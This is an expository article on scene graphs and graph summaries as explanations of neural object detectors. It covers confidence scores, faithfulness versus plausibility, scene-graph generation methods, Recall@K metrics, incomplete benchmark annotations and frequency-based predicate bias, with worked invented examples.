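# Symbolic and graph-based summaries as interpretations of neural perception models

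## What a graph can say about a perception model

A perception model is a neural network that turns images or other sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "there is a car here" or "this is a street at night". The network learns its parameters from examples, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about why it labeled one patch of pixels "bicycle" and another "motorcycle". Researchers and engineers therefore often describe the result in a more familiar form, as a graph of named things and relations, in which a line labeled "riding" might join a person to a bicycle. A graph summary is any such graph offered as a description of what a perception model detected or how it processed its input. A graph can describe the street accurately and still give a wrong account of how the network worked.

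### What a detector takes in and puts out

*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining detectors, describes object detection as answering the question "what objects are where?" The input is an image, represented as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The output is a list of detections, each with a box, a class label and a score. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to hold an object and then classify each region. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in one pass, which is faster and usually a little less accurate.

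In the family of detectors that *OV-DEIM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends, the network selects a fixed number of candidate objects, and its raw output for each one is a score per category and four numbers for the box (the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width). With the 80 categories of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that makes 84 numbers per candidate. A detector with a fixed vocabulary can only assign categories from that vocabulary. An open-vocabulary detector takes category names or short descriptions as text alongside the image and scores each candidate by how well it matches the text.

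A class score begins as a logit, which can be any real number. One common way to convert a logit z to a score between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which treats each class separately. Another is softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes, so that the scores add up to 1. If the logits are 2 for "car", 0 for "van" and 0 for "background", the sigmoid gives "car" a score of 0.88 and softmax gives it 0.79. The result is called the confidence score. Checking whether detections with a score of 0.88 are right 88% of the time requires a separate measurement of calibration.

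Some models don't provide confidence scores. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on finding waste in images. Two were vision-language models, which answer written instructions about a picture and can include box coordinates in the answer. Those two returned boxes without confidence scores, so the usual accuracy measure for detectors, which depends on ranking the boxes by confidence, was undefined for them. A graph built from such output therefore has no confidence scores for its nodes.

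Take an invented case: a street image in which a person is riding a bicycle and a car is also in view. A detector returns three boxes with these labels and scores:

| Label | Confidence score |
|---|---|
| car | 0.94 |
| bicycle | 0.52 |
| person | 0.46 |

### Graphs, ontologies and graph neural networks

*GraphNNK* (2026) gives the standard definition of a graph as a set of nodes and a set of edges, where each edge describes a relation between two nodes. In a scene graph, the nodes are objects and each edge is labeled with a named relation, called the predicate. The predicate and the two objects it connects form a triplet, such as "person, riding, bicycle".

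An ontology adds general knowledge to such facts. It is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with axioms from which a program can draw conclusions. Given the axioms that every bicycle is a vehicle and that anyone who rides a vehicle is a road user, a program can conclude from the triplet above that the person is a road user, even though no detector has that category. An ontology can also represent a vision model's own behaviour. *OCCAM* (2026) describes one with nodes for images, classes, concepts and pieces of evidence. Its edges record facts such as which class the model predicted for which image, and each piece of evidence has a number for how much the concept contributed.

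A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input. Each node starts with a list of numbers, such as a code for its object type. In each layer, the GNN combines the numbers of a node's neighbours by a sum, mean or maximum and merges the result with the node's own numbers, so after two layers a node also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a final readout step for predictions about the whole graph. This step condenses all the nodes into one list of numbers, from which an ordinary network computes the answer. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a GNN for explanation. Its graph describes a driving scene by object types and rough relations of distance, movement and position, and the GNN picks out the pairs of objects that matter for an explanation.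 The GNN is itself a trained network, so its choice of relevant objects is another prediction that needs checking.

Graphs are appealing largely for practical reasons. A few triplets fit on a line or two, and a reader with no training in machine learning can compare "person, riding, bicycle" with the photograph. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) rate graphs and trees as easy for people to understand but hard to construct, a judgement they present as qualitative. Graphs are also easy to search. *Yggdrasil* (2026), a paper on fast queries over three-dimensional scene graphs, notes that layers for objects, rooms and buildings let a search for something in one room skip all the others. Users can also write the rules that infer relations between objects, as in *A graph generation pipeline for critical infrastructures* (2025), which takes this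 approach chiefly because people can then inspect how the program reached a relation.

There is some evidence that applying rules to graphs also improves accuracy. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, turned written regulations on food, construction, online content and advertising into small programs and ran them over scene graphs. On their own benchmark, the system reached an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false violations) of 78.7, against about 52 for the same vision-language model with the rule text in its prompt. The gain comes from the whole system, including how it breaks rules into parts, so it does not measure the value of the graph alone.

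### Three claims that a graph can carry

A graph presented as an account of a detector may describe the scene, the detector's output, or the computation that produced the output. A description of the scene might be that a person, a bicycle and a car were in the street, and that the person was riding the bicycle. A description of the output gives the labels and scores the detector returned, and a description of the computation gives the steps by which it got from pixels to "bicycle". Each kind of description needs different evidence. A careful look at the photograph is usually enough to check the scene, and the detector's output file is enough to check the output. Checking the computation requires examining the network or experimenting on it.

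In the invented street image, the triplet "person, riding, bicycle" correctly describes the scene but not the detector's output, which contained three boxes and no relations. The word "riding" must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from a rule about overlapping boxes or a second network that labels pairs of objects.

A mismatch in the other direction appears in Soon and Hsieh's *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026), which describes a detector that draws correct boxes around small objects but gives them scores of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, so a cut-off at 0.3 removes them all. If one of those objects is a distant bird, a graph of the remaining detections will leave it out. The graph is then accurate about the filtered report but wrong about the scene. It also doesn't show that the network failed to locate the bird, because the network had computed the right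 box. GroundingDINO, one of the three detectors tested, gave small objects an average score of 0.180 and large ones 0.520, so such cases are not rare. "The report" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether it means the output before or after filtering.

An error that is harder to notice occurs when a graph is right about both the scene and the detector's report, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it about how the detector works. A node labelled "car" may lead them to think that the detector recognised the car by its shape and parts. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested how far detection depends on the surroundings instead. It used photographs with a single labelled object, kept the object's appearance and replaced the background with another natural scene that contained no detectable objects. Across five detectors, the number of missed objects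 per image rose by between 90% and 227%, while false alarms fell. The detectors had been relying partly on the background. Pasted objects can look unnatural, which might account for some of the misses, but the same dependence on context appeared in unaltered photographs. These averages don't show how much the background contributed to the detection of any particular car.

A claim about the computation can also be true when the claim about the scene is false. Suppose a detector labels a life-size photograph on the side of a bus as a person, and an internal graph, whose nodes stand for units or directions inside the network, traces the label to units that respond to faces and shoulders. If experiments on those units confirm this, the graph correctly describes how the network made its error, even though no person is standing there.

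### Faithful, plausible and fidelity

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) names some of these differences by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. The paper is about language models, but its terms have since spread to vision research. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively correct line of reasoning is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route.

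Readers can mistake a graph for a model's actual reasoning because it looks like reasoning. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) discusses models that answer questions about images. Some of these models also learn to produce a path of inference over the objects in an image. The path may be easy to follow and yet not determine the answer. A reader who sees "person, then bicycle, then riding" beside a correct answer will tend to assume that the model followed those steps.

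Asking people whether an explanation seems right doesn't show whether it describes how the model works, either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as evidence. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random but meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users who trust the better-looking highlights will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. A misleading explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on the supposed reasons, as a judge might when a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

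Fidelity is a narrower idea and easier to measure. It applies when the explanation is a surrogate, meaning a model that can make predictions of its own, and it is the share of cases in which the surrogate's output matches the original model's. A decision tree that agrees with an image classifier on 95 of 100 test images has a fidelity of 0.95. A surrogate with low fidelity must be wrong somewhere, because its decisions often differ from the ones it is meant to explain. High fidelity is weaker evidence that a surrogate is right, since inferring matching reasons from matching outputs requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because of two models with identical behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Wan and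 colleagues use "fidelity" differently, to mean the agreement between an explanation and the model's internal logic, which Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that they use proxies, each with its own assumptions. Reich and colleagues, for example, remove objects from the model's input and check whether the answer changes. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will diverge from the model on some inputs, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfect faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to state for which models and inputs an explanation is good enough to use. That seems the right standard for a three-node graph that stands in for a network with millions of parameters.

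### Where the graph stands in relation to the decision

Barez and colleagues distinguish between behavioural and mechanistic explanations, a distinction that applies throughout the study of graph summaries. Behavioural work studies only a model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic work examines the activations and parameters that produce the output and, by their criteria, must also support causal claims by intervening on those parts. An output graph contains only information from boxes, labels and scores, so it is behavioural however detailed it is. An internal graph is meant to be mechanistic, but it qualifies only once experiments show that the units have the influence its edges assign to them. A behavioural explanation is enough for many purposes, such as finding every video frame with a cyclist in it, which requires an accurate report but no knowledge of the mechanism.

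The graph's place in the system also matters. Most graph summaries come from a separate process that runs after the detector has produced its output, so deleting the graph would not change the decision. Wan and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect the model's reasoning, because they arise independently of the prediction. The alternative is to have the system decide only from the graph's nodes and edges. An error in the graph can then change the decision, and anyone can trace the decision back to the triplets behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. They give the example of attention, the weights by which some networks combine parts of their input. Researchers first took these weights for built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

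The safety checker of Kim and colleagues breaks a regulation into elementary statements, each about an object and its state or about a relation between two objects, and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It builds a scene graph for each image, counts a statement as true if the graph contains it, and computes the verdict from there. The graph is therefore a faithful account of how the checker gets from facts to a verdict, but it does not explain how trained networks extract those facts from pixels. When the detector misses an object, the result is what Kim and colleagues call a silent gap. For example, if a worker is missing from the graph, the checker finds no violation of a rule against working on a scaffold without a helmet. To recover some of the missing objects, they use another network, a vision-language model that suggests other search words whenever the detector's confidence stays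 below 0.8.

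## How scene-graph methods produce objects and relations

People made the first scene graphs by hand. *Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs* (Johnson, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) used graphs as search queries. To find photographs of a man standing on a boat, a user supplied a graph with those two objects and that relation, and a probabilistic model ranked photographs by how well their regions matched the graph. The project collected 5,000 hand-made graphs, and searching with graphs worked better than searching with objects alone. These graphs recorded what a person saw or wanted to find, not how a network worked.

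*Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to more than 100,000 photographs. Crowd workers described about 42 regions of each image in short phrases, such as "man jumping over fire hydrant". The project extracted objects, attributes and relations from these phrases, linked each word to an entry in the dictionary database WordNet, and merged the regions' graphs into one graph per image. The average image had 21 objects and 18 relations. Because these are the relations that people thought worth mentioning, the dataset probably leaves out many obvious ones, such as the hydrant standing on the pavement.

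The workers could use any words they liked, so they produced more than 53,000 object names and 27,000 predicates, according to *Fine-Grained is Too Coarse* by Neau, Santos and colleagues. Over half of these occurred only once. Researchers cut the list to the 150 most frequent object classes and the 50 most frequent predicates. This version, called VG150, is still the usual benchmark for networks that produce scene graphs from images.

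### The three factors

Most methods divide the job into boxes, object labels and relations. If I is the image, B the set of boxes, O their labels, R the relations and G the whole graph, the standard formula, given by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Semantic Ambiguity for Scene Graph Generation*, is

P(G|I) = P(B|I) × P(O|I,B) × P(R|I,B,O)

The first factor is the probability of a set of boxes given the image, which the region-proposing part of a detector supplies. The second is the probability of the labels once the boxes are fixed. Many methods let objects influence each other's labels, so that a blurred shape beneath a person is more likely to be labelled a bicycle. The third is the probability of the predicates given the labels, the boxes and the pixels. In *Scene Graph Generation*, a survey of 138 papers, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a fourth factor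 for attributes such as colour, but note that most researchers treat attributes as a separate topic.

The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any model. A method introduces an assumption when it passes only the best answer from each stage to the next and discards the alternatives and their probabilities.

The third factor also affects what a scene graph can explain. Because it depends on O, the relation network receives the object names and can learn to predict predicates from them. It also depends on I, so the network uses information from the pixels that the detector did not output. The graph's edges are therefore a second network's predictions about the scene, and the graph is not an output graph, which would use only the boxes, labels and scores.

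### From boxes to ranked triplets

The invented street image from the previous section shows what a two-stage method discards. The detector scored the car at 0.94, the bicycle at 0.52 and the person riding it at 0.46.

The method first proposes boxes. An object that gets no box can never become a node, however visible it is.

Several boxes usually cover the same object, so the next step removes duplicates. The common procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. This step can also delete real objects. For example, it might remove a child on a seat behind the rider as a duplicate of the rider.

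The method then removes objects that score below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the car and the bicycle but removes the person, so the graph shows a bicycle alone in the road. A reader might reasonably conclude that nobody was on it, although the detector had scored a person at 0.46, only 0.06 below the bicycle. A threshold of 0.45 would have kept all three objects.

Each remaining box takes its highest-scoring label. If the detector had also given the bicycle's box a score of 0.47 for "motorcycle", the graph would not show it. Some methods avoid this loss by keeping the whole distribution of labels on the node.

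The method then forms ordered pairs of objects, because "person, riding, bicycle" is not the same as "bicycle, riding, person". There are n(n − 1) such pairs for n objects, so deleting the rider, which left two objects instead of three, also reduced the number of possible edges from six to two. Each edge joins exactly two objects, so a man handing a cup to a woman becomes two or three separate triplets, none of which describes the handover.

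For each pair, the relation network combines features of the two objects with features of the area that encloses both. It scores every predicate in the vocabulary, usually along with an option for "no relation", and normally keeps only the highest-scoring one. Yang and colleagues describe three ways several predicates can be right at once. Two can be near-synonyms, as when a man is "carrying" or "holding" an umbrella. One can be more specific than the other, as when a cat is "on" or "laying on" a bench. They can also describe different aspects of the scene, as when a man is "using" a laptop and "in front of" it. A graph with one predicate per pair leaves out these alternatives. Yang and colleagues instead draw the features of each pair from a probability distribution, so repeated runs can return different predicates.

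Finally, the method ranks the triplets, usually by the product of their subject, object and predicate scores, and returns the top K, often 50 or 100. Suppose the person had survived the threshold, and the relation network gave "riding" a score of 0.8 for the person and bicycle, and "near" a score of 0.6 for the bicycle and car. The first triplet would score 0.46 × 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.19 and the second 0.52 × 0.94 × 0.6 = 0.29. The vaguer and less certain relation would rank higher because the car's detection score is much higher than the person's.

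*Revisiting Scene Graph Generation from the Perspective of Detector-Conditioned Reachability* (Qu, Bideau and colleagues, 2026) measured how missed objects affect scene-graph generation. The researchers trained a detector and sorted the annotated triplets in the Visual Genome test images by whether it had found both objects. Of 152,226 triplets, 54,123 (about 36%) had at least one missed object. A model that paired up the detector's objects recovered 53.8% of the triplets with both objects detected within its top 100 predictions per image, but only 0.3% of those with a missed object. Fine-tuning the detector together with the relation network did not solve the problem. A stronger detector reduced the share of triplets with a missed object, but only to 28%.

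Fine-tuning changes the detector, so even the graph's nodes may not match the original detector's output. This matters to anyone who wants to use the graph as an explanation.

### Methods that predict whole triplets

One-stage methods predict objects and relations together, without first building a list of objects. *RelCheck* (2026), which uses scene graphs to correct false statements by vision-language models, describes a well-known example, RelTR. The network has a fixed number of slots, and each slot outputs a complete triplet with both boxes in a single pass. During training, Hungarian matching assigns each annotated triplet to a different slot so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The loss then trains each assigned slot to output its triplet and the rest to output nothing. RelTR is fast, but it is still limited to the same 50 predicates.

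A slot can in principle find a rider whom a detector would have missed. In tests by Qu and colleagues, a model with only slots recovered 5.9% of the triplets with a missed object, up from 0.3%, but its recovery of the remaining triplets fell from 53.8% to 49.0%. A model that combined both approaches recovered 5.2% and 54.3%, respectively. One-stage methods therefore help somewhat, but they still miss most triplets with a hard-to-detect object.

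Open-vocabulary methods accept or generate relation phrases from ordinary language, such as "leaning against" or "partially covering". This makes edges more precise, but it also makes it easier for a model to report relations that the input doesn't support. *CAGE-SGG* (Guang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports "cup on table" because cups and tables often occur together, although a person is holding the cup. The paper's method tests each proposed relation by altering the evidence for it. The score for "cup on table" should drop when the table is removed from the input and stay roughly the same when only the background changes.

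Other methods change what nodes or relations represent. Panoptic scene graphs replace boxes with outlines and include background regions such as sky or grass. In video graphs, relations can begin and end over time. 3D graphs give objects positions in space. Zhu and colleagues recommend this because a photograph shows a scene from only one viewpoint, which can make it hard to tell whether a bicycle is beside a car or several metres behind it. However, a 3D graph may combine many views, so a node may not correspond to any single detection.

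### Graphs written by language models

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can write a scene graph directly as structured text. *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025) still works through pairs of objects, prompting the model to name the relation between each pair. *SGG-R³* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the entire graph in one response. The model lists the categories it finds, then gives a box for every object in each category, then writes the relations by type (spatial, possessive and interactive).

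Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in two phases. In the first, it learned to imitate example graphs. The human annotations were sparse, so a larger model added relations to the examples, and a filter kept only the additions that were similar in meaning to an annotated relation. This led the trained model to produce about 13 more relations per image on VG150. In the second phase, reinforcement learning rewarded correct format, categories, boxes and relations, with extra weight for rare predicates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added relations may be false. The number of edges in such a graph therefore depends partly on how another model filled in the training data, and a denser graph doesn't necessarily mean that the network perceived more.

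After imitation training alone, a 2-billion-parameter model from an earlier project produced unusable, badly formatted output for 75% of the VG150 validation images. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.1%.

### Recall@K and mean Recall@K

The standard test asks how many of the annotated triplets appear among a model's K highest-ranked ones. Lorenz, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics*, wrote out the definition because most earlier papers had left details to their code. A predicted object matches an annotated one if the class is the same and the IoU exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. Each annotated object can have only one match, and the test drops any triplet with an unmatched object. If G is the set of annotated triplets and X the set of remaining predictions from the top K, then

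Recall@K = |G ∩ X| / |G|

averaged over all images. Mean Recall@K first computes this separately for each predicate that occurs in the annotations and then takes the average, so that "riding" counts as much as "on".

Suppose the annotations for a street photograph are "car, on, road", "bicycle, on, road", "sign, on, pole" and "person, riding, bicycle", and two models each find some of them:

| Model | Annotated triplets found | Recall | Mean recall |
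|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three with "on" | 3/4 = 0.75 | (3/3 + 0/1) / 2 = 0.50 |
| B | one with "on", and "riding" | 2/4 = 0.50 | (1/3 + 1/1) / 2 = 0.67 |

Model A has higher recall, and model B has higher mean recall. A model with no box for the rider cannot exceed a recall of 0.75 on this photograph, however good its relation network is. Lorenz and colleagues define a separate measure of this limit, the recall a perfect relation network would reach with the objects found.

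Common predicates dominate the annotations, so a model's ordinary recall depends heavily on getting those right. Khan, Ilievski and colleagues, in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Visual Reasoning with Scene Graphs and Common Sense Knowledge*, note that "on", "has" and "in" are prevalent in Visual Genome, although "man, riding, bike" is more informative than "man, on, bike". The panoptic benchmark PSG, which has 56 predicates and more careful annotations, has the same problem. Lorenz, Barthel and colleagues (2023), in *Haystack*, found that "on", "beside" and "over" make up 52% of its labels. A model that got only those three right would have a recall of 0.42.

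Missing annotations cause a different error. If the annotators of the street photograph did not record that the car is near the bicycle, a model that reports this relation gets no credit and uses up one of its K places. The field measures recall because annotations are incomplete. Average precision, the usual measure for detectors, would count correct but unannotated triplets as false, as *Scene Graph Generation from Objects, Phrases and Region Captions* (2017) explained. Recall ignores false positives, so a model that finds all four annotated triplets and adds 46 absurd ones has a perfect Recall@50. High recall therefore doesn't show that the edges in a displayed graph are true, which is what someone relying on the graph most needs to know.

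The answer "person, riding, bicycle" also counts as a miss if the annotator wrote "person, on, bicycle". *SPAN* (2023) criticises both recall measures for this strictness about synonyms and for their sensitivity to annotation noise. A variant of the test allows several predicates per pair, so a model's second guess can count, but it still gives no credit for a relation that no annotator recorded.

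The *Haystack* project collected negative labels as well as positive ones. Its annotators saw one pair of objects and one proposed predicate at a time and marked the predicate as right or wrong. They labeled about 25,000 relations with rare predicates, and for those relations evaluators can distinguish a false edge from one that nobody checked.

### Where performance stands

Recall@50 on VG150 has changed little in eight years. In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, the 2018 method Motifs has a Recall@50 of 32.1% and a mean Recall@50 of 5.5%. Their 2026 model reaches 33.5% and 10.3%. It has less than a quarter as many parameters and runs about seven times as fast, so much of the progress has been in efficiency. With a stronger image network and more object candidates, its scores rise to 38.8% and 11.7%.

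Developers can raise mean recall much further if they accept lower recall. *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) calls this trade-off inherent and notes that training usually fixes the balance. When Qu and colleagues adjusted the logits to favour rare predicates, mean Recall@50 rose from 10.3% to 22.2%, but Recall@50 fell from 33.5% to 25.3%. Whether a graph has "on" or "riding" between the same two objects can therefore depend on a setting the developer chose.

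Feng and colleagues compared their language model with other methods on VG150, allowing 100 triplets per image. The other methods included OvSGTR, which is open-vocabulary, and DSGG, which is one-stage, both from 2024.

| Method | Recall@100 | Mean Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a 72-billion-parameter model, pair by pair | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| SGG-R³ after imitation training | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| SGG-R³ after reinforcement learning | 36.0% | 14.8% |
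| OvSGTR | 41.3% | 8.8% |
| DSGG | 38.5% | 17.3% |

On PSG, the trained language model had the highest scores, with 52.5% recall and 44.3% mean recall, slightly ahead of DSGG's 50.0% and 43.4%. Feng and colleagues suggest that older methods keep an advantage on VG150 because they check every pair of objects, while a language model covers only the relations it generates. Finding the objects is still hard. Their best model located 50.1% of the annotated objects in VG150, twice as many as a general model ten times its size without this training.

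Commercial models have also done poorly without special training. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) tested several on scene graphs for video, under a strict and a lenient matching rule. For relations, Gemini-3-flash had an F1 score of 0.117 under the strict rule and 0.158 under the lenient one, while GPT-5.4-mini had 0.038 and 0.050. Both are lighter models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so these results don't show what larger or newer ones can do.

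Graphs look far better when they are tested on whether their contents are correct. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) builds scene graphs to train language models in visual reasoning. It reports that Gemini-3-Pro checked 1,000 of these graphs and judged 94.5% of 22,029 nodes and 92.9% of 26,283 edges to be correct. Gemini-3-Pro is itself a model and may share some errors with the system that made the graphs. The project did not measure how many objects the graphs left out, because labelling everything in an image was too difficult.

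### Errors in the detection benchmarks

Scene-graph methods depend on detectors, and the standard data for training and testing detectors is incomplete too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used datasets. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, others drew the boxes, and then at least 11 people judged each object's class. Experts separately searched a sample of images for objects missing from the old and new labels.

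| Dataset | Original objects | Objects after relabelling | Change | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation images) | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Missing boxes were the most common error in all four datasets. In COCO, Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and 254 wrong classes.

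The largest increases need some caution because they partly reflect a change of rules. KITTI, a set of driving scenes, deliberately marks some regions as "don't care", and COCO sometimes labels a group of objects as one, whereas the new annotations include the individual objects. The COCO figures also don't fit together well. If every added object had been a true omission, the original labels would have missed about 29% of objects, but the experts estimated 13.1%. When the count was limited to objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% support from annotators, the number of missing boxes fell to 2,685 in COCO and from 22,710 to 961 in KITTI. Most omissions are therefore small or doubtful objects, though a small object in a driving scene may be a distant cyclist.

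The corrections changed detector scores considerably. On COCO, the average precision of the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO fell from 56.9% to 52.1%. On KITTI, YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7% to 26.7%, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because some detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects. The detectors' ranking stayed largely the same, so the old benchmarks remain useful for choosing between models. They are less reliable for deciding whether a particular graph node is an error, since the detector may have found an object the annotators missed.

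### Graphs that look complete, and graphs too dense to read

A fixed vocabulary excludes some objects and relations from scene graphs. Neau and colleagues found that cutting Visual Genome to 150 object classes and 50 predicates reduced the average graph from 19.02 relations to 6.98, and that more than 28% of the remaining graphs contain a single relation. Models trained on this data learn from graphs that lack most of the relations people had described. The graphs they produce still look complete, because every node has a name, every edge has a predicate, and nothing marks an object outside the 150 classes.

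The absence of an edge is ambiguous for the same reason. The two objects may be unrelated, or the vocabulary may lack a term for their relation. The triplet may have ranked just below the top K, or a threshold may have deleted one of the objects, as happened to the rider. The finished graph looks the same in all these cases, so a reader of the graph who sees no rider on the bicycle can't tell whether the detector found no one there or found someone with a score of 0.46.

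Larger vocabularies and more detailed annotation add useful information to scene graphs. *FG-GraphBench* (2026) built more detailed graphs for scenes from the Action Genome dataset and gave them to four language models as text alongside the images. The models described the scenes better with these graphs than with the original ones, which left out relevant objects and relations.

Scene graphs soon become hard to read as they gain detail. The images in *Haystack* contain 16 objects on average, which allows 240 ordered pairs, and each pair could have several true predicates. Even the usual top 50 or 100 triplets are far too many to compare with a photograph at a glance. Wan and colleagues judge that graphs are easy for people to understand, which is plausible for a graph with a few edges but much less so for one with 50 or 100.

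Showing only the highest-ranked triplets makes the graph shorter but often leaves the least informative ones. Neau and colleagues found that, among the 25 most frequent triplets in VG150, 55.1% of occurrences describe a part of a whole, such as "man, has, head". These statements are nearly always true and can be guessed without seeing the picture. One model they tested predicted one triplet 14.5 times as often as it occurred in the annotations. They removed many such relations from the dataset but could not safely delete them all. For example, if a graph contains "person, has, hand" and "hand, holding, cup", it no longer shows who is holding the cup once the first triplet is removed.

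## Relations guessed from object names

The relation network in a two-stage method receives the names of two objects along with their pixels, and the names alone are often enough to guess the predicate. A man is usually "wearing" a shirt, and a window is usually "on" a building. A network that has learned these patterns can add a correct edge to a scene graph without relying much on the part of the image where the two objects meet.

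### The frequency baseline

In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) measured how well object names and predicates predict each other in Visual Genome. For a given pair of object names, the most common predicate was correct 70% of the time, and the five most common included the correct one 97% of the time. Knowing the predicate helped little in guessing the objects.

They turned this finding into a baseline that has no relation network. A detector finds and names the objects, and a table built from the training annotations supplies the probability of each predicate for each ordered pair of names. Suppose the training images contain 200 annotated relations from a person to a bicycle:

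| Predicate | Invented count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| riding | 120 | 0.60 |
| on | 50 | 0.25 |
| near | 20 | 0.10 |
| holding | 10 | 0.05 |

The baseline will then propose "person, riding, bicycle" for every person and bicycle the detector finds. For a person standing beside a parked bicycle, the right answer is "near", but the table still gives "riding" 0.60 and "near" 0.10. A stricter version only allows relations between objects whose boxes overlap. This rules out a person across the street but usually not someone standing next to the bicycle.

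Given only the images, the stricter version had a Recall@100 of 30.1%, and Motifs, the full neural network from the same paper, had 30.3%. Motifs had a larger lead when the test supplied the true boxes and names (67.1% against 62.2%), so the network learned something beyond the table. Motifs also contains its own table, a learned set of numbers for each pair of object names, which it adds to the predicate logits.

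In *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020) again drew attention to the 30.1%, which the best methods then beat by only 1.1 to 1.5 points. They wrote that this made the more complex models "almost useless". That is a little harsh, since the table and the network miss the same triplets when an object goes undetected, which narrows the gap between them.

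### The comparison on recent models

Those figures are old, but *RelateAnything* (Neau, September 2026) reports a similar result from a similar comparison. It tests a frequency table against a new relation model that receives pixels and boxes but no object names. The test supplied the true boxes and pairs and measured how often each method's first choice of predicate was correct. In the table below, "per edge" is the plain average, and "per predicate" gives every predicate equal weight.

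| Benchmark | Per edge: table | Per edge: model | Per predicate: table | Per predicate: model | Edges only the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG150 | 68.4% | about 58% | 18.9% | about 35% | 6.9% |
| PSG | 50.9% | 43.3% | 20.7% | 31.6% | 12.8% |
| IndoorVG | 67.9% | 57.3% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 8.2% |

The table scores higher than the model on the measure that resembles ordinary recall, but clearly lower when rare predicates count as much as common ones. Neau concludes that a measure on which a table can win without using the image doesn't measure the understanding of relations, but warns against concluding that vision is unnecessary or that the model is weak. The table had the true object names, which no deployed system has, and the model had not trained on these benchmarks. The model also loses credit for answering "wearing" where the annotation has "wears".

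A language model can replace the table. *Hallucinate, Ground, Repeat* (2025) prompts GPT-4o with a list of object names and pairs, telling it to visualise a realistic scene and give the five most likely relations for each pair. Some trained systems also still use dataset statistics. The comparison of methods in *Learning Context-Conditioned Predicate Semantics via Prototype Feedback* (2026) marks those that use predicate frequencies or co-occurrences to handle rare predicates.

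### Subtracting the guess

Tang and colleagues wanted to keep useful statistical knowledge, such as the fact that people read books rather than eat them. In their view, the harmful part is the bias towards vague, frequent predicates, which reduces "walking on", "sitting on" and "lying on" a beach to "on".

Their remedy runs the relation network twice. The first run is normal. In the second, the program replaces the visual features of the two objects with a neutral value, the average over the training set, but keeps the object names and the surrounding scene. The second run shows what the network would predict from context alone, and the program subtracts it from the first. The result is the total direct effect:

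TDE = Y(x, z, u) − Y(x̄, z, u)

Here Y stands for the predicate logits, x for the features of the two objects, x̄ for the neutral value, z for the object names and u for the image. For the person standing beside the bicycle, the logits might be:

| Predicate | Normal run | Features wiped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| riding | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| on | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| near | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
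| holding | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

"Riding" scores highest in the normal run, almost entirely because of the context. After the subtraction, the top score goes to "near", because the image of this person and bicycle raised its logit the most.

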